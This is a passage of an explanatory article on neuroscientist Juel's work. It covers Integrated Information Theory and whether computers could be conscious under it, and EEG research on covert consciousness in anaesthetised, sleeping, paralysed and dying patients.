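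The letter that called IIT pseudoscience followed in 2023. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist who took his doctorate with Tononi but has also published on the theory's problems, wrote a prominent reply. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"*, he objected to a large panel of experts settling such a question by declaration. He also pointed out, in *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*, that there are no perfect brain scans for testing any theory of consciousness, yet the letter singled out IIT.

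Hoel is right that the measurement problem is general. IIT also makes a prediction about silent neurons that could turn out false, which is hard to reconcile with calling it "pseudoscience". But confirming that prediction would mainly support the theory's account of brains. It would be weaker support for what the theory implies about power grids or computers, where researchers cannot use reports of experience to confirm the result.

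### Requirements for a theory, and a wiki

In a 2021 talk, *Minimal requirements for scientific theories of consciousness*, Juel and Matteo Grasso proposed six standards for any such theory (the abstract is on Juel's *Sitemap*). A theory should explain whether any given physical system, "including non-neural, non-biological systems", is conscious at a given moment, and what its experience is like. It should start from experience itself, and its measurements should not rely solely on behaviour or stimuli. Researchers should validate the theory on people whose consciousness nobody disputes, such as healthy, awake adults who can describe their experience. It should also be possible to prove the theory false, at least in those people.

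Researchers of any school would accept most of this list. But it also demands that a theory explain the subjective side of consciousness "rather than functions or physical properties that accompany them". Someone who thinks consciousness is a function would reject that demand, so the list favours theories like IIT. Juel and Grasso offered the list as an initial set and asked the audience how to amend it.

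The online course that Juel helped to write follows the same order of work, starting with humans and then moving to other systems. Hendren, Grasso, Juel and Tononi published version 1.0 of the course, *Integrated Information Theory Wiki*, on 30 June 2024. It explains the axioms, the postulates and the calculation of Φ, and includes a glossary and answers to common questions. Version 1.0 covers only the theory's foundations, and the parts on experimental evidence and wider implications were still to come. In September 2025, Juel, Grasso and Hendren released a podcast series on the wiki's content.

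### The argument about computers

The IIT Wiki includes the question "Are computers conscious according to IIT?" In early 2026, it still had no finished answer and referred readers to *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024). Juel is not an author of that study or of the essay by Marshall and colleagues that summarises it. His published position on machines comes from joint work, namely the 2021 talk, the wiki and IIT 4.0, whose postulates apply in principle to any system of units. His *Media* page lists several interviews from 2025 on consciousness and dreams, none billed as being about AI.

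Findlay and colleagues test the idea that two systems that do the same thing must have the same experience. They start with a target system of four on-off units, P, Q, R and S. It has 16 possible states, and a table specifies which state follows each. They design a simple computer of 117 units to simulate it. Like ordinary computers, this one keeps its program in memory. The program contains the target's table, and four data units hold the current simulated state. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among inputs, uses that state to find the next one in the table. A buffer holds the result until a clock signal lets the data units change. The computer needs eight updates to simulate one step of the target, but it reproduces the target's sequence of states indefinitely.

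The researchers then apply IIT to the physical units of each system. The four-unit target forms a single integrated whole, with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole has no integrated information, because it can be divided without any loss. It splits into 24 small systems, each with a Φ of 6 or less. According to Marshall and colleagues, one reason is that much of the computer's activity passes through a few bottlenecks.

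The computer's parts do not combine into larger units that reproduce the target's structure, such as the whole registers or processors that a critic might consider the right units to analyse. IIT allows larger units and longer time steps if they give a higher score, but each larger unit must itself have integrated causal power. When the researchers programmed the computer to simulate a different four-unit system, the new target's structure was very different from the old one's, but the computer's structure stayed much the same.

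They argue that a bigger machine of the same design could simulate any system, even the neurons of a human brain, but would still break up into small pieces. Running AI software on it would therefore add nothing to the machine's consciousness, however capable the software became. Each piece would still have a trace of experience. Accordingly, the funder Tiny Blue Dot's page on Tononi's project, *Estimate Integrated Information for Computer Architectures*, uses the phrase "negligibly conscious".

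These conclusions follow from IIT and are not independent evidence that computers lack experience. The theory also implies that the four-unit target has more experience than any part of a conventional computer simulating a whole brain, which some readers will take as a reason to doubt the theory.

### The functionalist objection

Computational functionalists believe that the right computations are enough for consciousness, whatever hardware carries them out. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) criticizes Tononi and Christof Koch's earlier version of the IIT claim. In a well-known thought experiment that illustrates the difficulty, surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with digital parts that respond exactly as the neurons did, until a conventional computer has taken over all their functions. The person still describes the blue of the sky in the same words.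 According to IIT, the experience has gone, yet the person could not have reported losing it at any point.

The IIT reply, in *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), is that consciousness is a matter of "being" rather than "doing". In the thought experiment, the person's words stay the same by stipulation, so they cannot show that the experience survived. According to IIT, a silicon brain with nearly the same causal structure as a natural one would be conscious as we are, so the material is not the problem.

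That position is consistent, but it makes reports good evidence in healthy adults and no evidence in the rebuilt person. Marshall and colleagues accept that confidence about machines depends on how well IIT does in humans. They consider its main success in humans to be the prediction that consciousness needs both differentiation and integration, which led to PCI. They add that proponents of many newer theories now claim to explain the same finding, though only IIT predicted it. So PCI gives little help in choosing between IIT and a functionalist theory that also requires differentiation and integration.

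Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, defend a version of functionalism that concedes some points to IIT. They agree that matching outputs are not enough for consciousness, since a huge lookup table could match a brain's outputs. What matters to them is how a system's internal parts would respond if someone interfered with them. They argue that if consciousness depends on that kind of organisation, a simulation with the same organisation is conscious too. They do not claim that any existing computer qualifies, and they ask anyone who denies consciousness to a simulation to name the structure it lacks.

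Findlay and colleagues do name one, so the dispute is about which parts of the computer count. If someone flips the data unit for P at the start of a cycle, eight updates later the other data units hold the values that Q, R and S would have held if P had been flipped in the target. A functionalist could conclude that the computer has the target's organisation after all. A defender of IIT would answer that the four data units affect one another only through the multiplexer, the buffer and the clock, and that the calculation has to include these.

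The result covers only conventional computers. Marshall and colleagues propose repeating the comparison on neuromorphic hardware, whose circuits imitate the layout of a nervous system and lack the bottlenecks of a conventional computer. They do not yet know whether such hardware would form one large integrated system or break up as the 117-unit computer did. The calculation would also be harder, because the shortcuts that made it manageable for the conventional computer depend on those bottlenecks.

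## Hospital research on unresponsive patients

Juel now leads a project at Kongsberg Hospital on covert consciousness, which is experience without any outward sign. An unresponsive person may have no experience at all, or may be dreaming, listening or in pain. The project grew out of earlier doubts about which states should be called "unconscious".

### Reasons for doubt

Nilsen, Juel and colleagues begin *Are we really unconscious in "unconscious" states?* (2022) with evidence from behaviour. Some of their best evidence comes from the isolated forearm technique. Before giving a muscle relaxant, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one arm to keep the drug out of it, so the patient can still move that hand. Some patients squeeze the hand on request while under an anaesthetic strong enough for surgery. By one estimate this happens in up to about 44% of cases, and the patient may remember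 nothing of it. Behaviour can also suggest more awareness than there is, since a sleepwalker can do complicated things while possibly experiencing nothing.

Later reports are not much more reliable. Propofol and many other anaesthetics impair memory, so people may forget a dream before anyone asks about it. In one study of ketamine anaesthesia, the only people who reported dreams were those who often remembered their dreams at home. Some of the others may have dreamt and forgotten. People who have just woken also tend to make things up.

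Even so, in the studies that Nilsen and colleagues cite, people reported dreams after between 20% and 70% of awakenings from the deeper stages of non-REM sleep. For general anaesthesia, the range was 11% to 74%. Such wide ranges suggest that the results depend a lot on how soon researchers ask and how they phrase the question.

A sceptic could answer that the dreams happened while the person was waking up. Nilsen and colleagues think it is up to the sceptic to prove this. But the claim that the dreams happened under anaesthesia seems to need evidence too, because nobody can date a dream to the minute. Their practical advice doesn't depend on when the dreams happened. They want researchers to record how closely a state resembles normal wakefulness and what the person can still do in it, and to leave open whether there is any experience. They accept that some states, such as brain death, are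 unconscious. They also acknowledge that the doctors and relatives of a brain-injured patient need an answer about consciousness, which a neutral description does not give.

### Unresponsive rats with complex brain responses

Ketamine is useful for studying this problem because it can make people unresponsive while leaving them with vivid dreams. In *Capacity for consciousness under ketamine anaesthesia is selectively associated with activity*, Arena, Juel and colleagues (2022) gave ketamine to six rats. They found the smallest dose at which a rat no longer reacted to a tail pinch, then roughly doubled it. In each condition, they sent about a hundred electrical pulses into the motor cortex and calculated a variant of PCI from the response at 16 electrodes.

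PCI averaged 78 in the awake rats, 60 under the light dose and 24 under the heavy one. The brain's response to a pulse lasted about a third of a second in awake rats and under the light dose, but less than half as long under the heavy dose. So the rats stopped reacting to pain well before their brain responses became short and simple.

The fall from 78 to 60 narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054), but a larger set of recordings showed a significant difference, so light ketamine probably lowers PCI somewhat. The heavy dose always came after the light one, so time under the drug may have contributed to the steeper fall.

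The team also compared fast and slow brain waves at each electrode to estimate how active that patch of cortex was. Under the light dose, activity fell significantly only in parts of the motor and touch areas. The heavy dose reduced it further in the posteromedial cortex, at the back near the midline, and activity there accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in PCI. This is relevant to the debate over whether the front or the back of the cortex matters more for experience. The team used PCI as their indicator of consciousness, but rats cannot report whether they are dreaming. The study therefore shows that PCI can differ from responsiveness, but not what the rats experienced.

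### Complexity and dream reports

Researchers can wake sleeping volunteers and ask whether they were dreaming. In *EEG Signal Diversity Varies With Sleep Stage and Aspects of Dream Experience*, Aamodt and colleagues (2021) kept people awake for a night, let them sleep in the laboratory the next morning and woke them repeatedly. They compared awakenings from a single, mid-depth stage of non-REM sleep so that differences between stages could not explain the result. Signal diversity was no higher before reports of a dream than before reports of no experience.

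Among the dreams, however, Lempel-Ziv complexity over the back of the head was higher when the volunteer rated the dream as more like perceiving than thinking. The team tested three measures over two regions, and this was the only one of the six results that remained significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.0033, threshold 0.0042).

Aamodt, Nilsen and colleagues (2023), in *EEG Lempel-Ziv complexity varies with sleep stage*, found no clear link between EEG complexity and dreaming. They recruited 27 volunteers, had them get up three hours early and recorded their sleep that evening. They collected 99 reports from the same sleep stage: 73 dreams with some content, 16 dreams whose content the person had forgotten, and 10 reports of no experience. Complexity over the back of the head was nearly identical in all three groups. It also had no detectable relation to how perceptual,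 vivid or varied the dreams were.

The team had changed some details, including the version of Lempel-Ziv complexity. Repeating the analysis with the old version gave largely the same results, so the new version does not explain the failure. They had also replaced a single scale running from thought to perception with two separate ones, which might have affected the result. The simpler explanation is that the 2021 result was due to chance.

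Bajwa, Nilsen and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about propofol, in the study with 24 reports of experience, five of no experience and 23 failed or unusable attempts. PCI fell from 54 in wakefulness to 22 under sedation, and Lempel-Ziv complexity fell from 0.309 in wakefulness with eyes closed to 0.274. Under sedation, neither measure differed significantly between reports of experience and reports of no experience. Average PCI was higher before reports of no experience (27 against 22), while Lempel-Ziv complexity was slightly lower (0.270 against 0.278).

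Five reports are too few to rule out a real difference, and one volunteer who dreamt and forgot it would make up a fifth of the group. If the published spreads are standard errors, the data are compatible with a true difference in Lempel-Ziv complexity of up to about 0.027, roughly three quarters of the drop from lying awake with closed eyes to deep sedation. A short dream just before waking would also have had little effect on PCI, because the team measured it over about ten minutes and stopped a minute before waking the volunteer.

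The 24 reports of experience are informative even without a comparison group. Both measures were at levels that researchers usually associate with unconsciousness, but most people who could answer described an experience. A low score is therefore poor evidence that someone is unconscious, unless most of those experiences arose during waking. Bajwa and colleagues conclude that researchers should at least stop calling low-complexity states unconscious.

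Other studies are more encouraging about EEG. *Dreaming during anaesthesia*, a 2026 review, reports that complexity tends to be better preserved during dreaming than during unconsciousness. Part of that evidence comes from an experiment in which only the ketamine group dreamt, so the drug itself may explain the difference. A stronger result comes from a database of 2,643 awakenings of 505 people, to which Juel's group contributed recordings. According to the abstract on Juel's *Sitemap*, EEG features could predict whether a sleeper would report an experience, in both REM and non-REM sleep. The EEG may therefore contain information about dreaming that Lempel-Ziv complexity and PCI miss.

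### Awake but paralysed

In 2020 Juel could not rule out that his DTF method was partly detecting relaxed muscles. Halder, Juel and colleagues (2026; preprint 2025) examined this in *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*, using recordings from Flinders University in Australia. Between 2006 and 2008, anaesthetists there had completely paralysed healthy volunteers who were wide awake. Ten people volunteered, but four could not tolerate having the airway device inserted while awake. The other six could signal with one isolated hand for up to 18 minutes. They then received propofol while still paralysed.

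A marker of consciousness should give the same result in both awake conditions and a different result under sedation. For each measure, the team trained a classifier on normal wakefulness and sedation, then tested it on five-second segments from awake, paralysed volunteers. The classifier using Lempel-Ziv complexity separated normal wakefulness from sedation almost perfectly, but it labelled none of the awake, paralysed segments "aware".

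Lempel-Ziv complexity averaged 0.84 in normal wakefulness, 0.62 in awake paralysis and 0.55 under sedation, so about three quarters of the total drop came with paralysis alone. The drop was largest at electrodes near big muscles. Muscles produce rapid, irregular electrical bursts that make an EEG recording more varied, and paralysis removes these bursts.

Paralysis also affected Juel's own DTF marker and led to wrong labels, although six people are too few to show how large the effect is. Alpha-wave strength performed best, correctly labelling 93% of the segments recorded while volunteers were awake and paralysed. But the uncertainty range for that figure was 44% to 97%, and different anaesthetics affect alpha waves differently. The team also could not confirm that the sedated volunteers were unconscious. All six later remembered nothing, but propofol impairs memory.

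This result matters for anaesthesia because doctors use muscle relaxants in about 62% of general anaesthetics. It also means that relaxed muscles may have caused some of the fall in Lempel-Ziv complexity in the propofol study. Slack face and neck muscles could lower a dying patient's measured complexity in the same way. PCI is probably less vulnerable because it depends on the average response to many pulses, but Halder and colleagues did not test it.

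Mental effort seems to be a smaller concern. Signal diversity and PCI did not change during a hard memory task, in which volunteers memorised strings of up to 20 consonants and held them in mind for 20 seconds. Nilsen and colleagues (2024) therefore suggest using such measures with patients who cannot pay attention or follow instructions. The study had only 12 volunteers, so it could have missed a small effect, but it would probably have detected a large one.

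### Dying patients at Kongsberg Hospital

Many people become entirely unresponsive in their last days, some partly because of sedatives given to relieve suffering. Staff then have to judge from faces and movements whether the patient is comfortable. Among dying patients who could still communicate, more than half were short of breath, nearly half were in pain and nearly a third were anxious, according to figures cited by Hov, Førde and colleagues (2025) in *Perspectives, attitudes and experiences of introducing noninvasive medical technologies in end-of-life care*. If some patients stay conscious after they can no longer speak, such symptoms may continue untreated. Relatives would also like to know whether the patient can still hear them.

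The Research Council of Norway is funding Juel's project on this with 7.9 million kroner. His CV lists the award as a four-year Young Research Talents grant from 2022, while *Funding & Rewards* dates it to 2023. Work began in 2024. His *Projects* page lists Gernot Ernst, Sebastian Halder, Silje Aukrust and Anne Marthe Peveri among his collaborators.

The project has two phases. In the first, the team chooses the most promising measures, adapts them for palliative care and tests them on healthy volunteers and patients. In the second, they will use the best ones at the bedsides of unresponsive, dying patients and assess whether the results help staff. They plan to involve patients, relatives, interest organisations and clinicians throughout. The ethical aim is to improve dying people's care and protect their dignity, rather than simply put them through another procedure.

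The order of the phases matters because researchers have no good way to check their results in the second. They can wake a sleeping or sedated volunteer and ask what the person experienced, but a dying patient will usually never be able to confirm or correct what researchers inferred from the EEG.

The project's abstract also states that as many as 43% of unresponsive patients have turned out to be wrongly classified as unconscious. It gives no source for this figure, which concerns patients with disorders of consciousness, such as the unresponsive wakefulness syndrome that can follow a brain injury. The figure is not a sound estimate for palliative care, where patients are unresponsive for other reasons. The project is meant to find out how often dying patients are covertly conscious.

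Juel's publication list, which runs to 2025, has no EEG results from dying patients. Hov and colleagues described the project as ongoing in September 2025, and Juel's affiliation in the May 2026 paralysis paper is still Kongsberg Hospital.

### An empty review

Palliative care has a strong tradition of removing equipment from dying patients, so an EEG cap may be unwelcome even if it works. Hov, Juel and four others therefore searched for studies of what patients, relatives and staff think about introducing noninvasive devices at the very end of life. They screened 3,288 articles and read 94 in full, but none met their criteria.

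This is partly because the criteria were narrow. The patients had to be close to death and in a healthcare institution, the device had to be attached to the body, and the study had to report someone's views or experiences of it. The team considered widening the search but decided this would make the question less focused.

*Noninvasive monitoring technologies to identify discomfort and distressing symptoms*, a related review from 2024, found a variety of devices for monitoring pain, agitation and level of consciousness, but few studies of whether people accept them. In *Implementation of a digital distress detection system in palliative care*, also from 2024, researchers interviewed palliative care staff about one such device. Although one physician described the usual attitude as "high touch, low tech", most of the staff were open to technology that helped the patient, as long as it was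 not a burden and did not replace personal care. This is encouraging for Juel's project, although staff cannot speak for patients or their families. Hov plans to lead a new study of what those affected think about using medical technology with unresponsive, dying patients.

### Pain and depression

Two newer projects use related methods. One is PaiNeuro, which Halder has led since 2025, with Ernst and Kaja Buen. It aims to measure pain objectively from signals in the nervous system, which would help patients who cannot describe their pain. The *Projects* page does not yet include a method or any results.

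The other is a trial of ketamine and TMS for depression, which started in 2026 with 4.5 million kroner from the regional health authority, Helse Sør-Øst. Up to a third of patients with major depression do not respond to standard treatment. Both ketamine and TMS are thought to make the brain more able to change, but their benefits can be short-lived or require repeated sessions. The researchers plan to give one low-dose infusion of ketamine followed by two sessions of rapid magnetic pulses, all in one day. They will compare this with sham stimulation and midazolam, a sedative whose noticeable effects make it harder for patients to guess which drug they received. They hope the combination will work better or last longer than either treatment alone.

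It is unclear who leads the trial. Juel writes in his CV that he received the funding to lead a two-year project, but his Projects page lists André Nilsen as leader, in collaboration with Ernst. Juel may hold the grant while Nilsen runs the trial.
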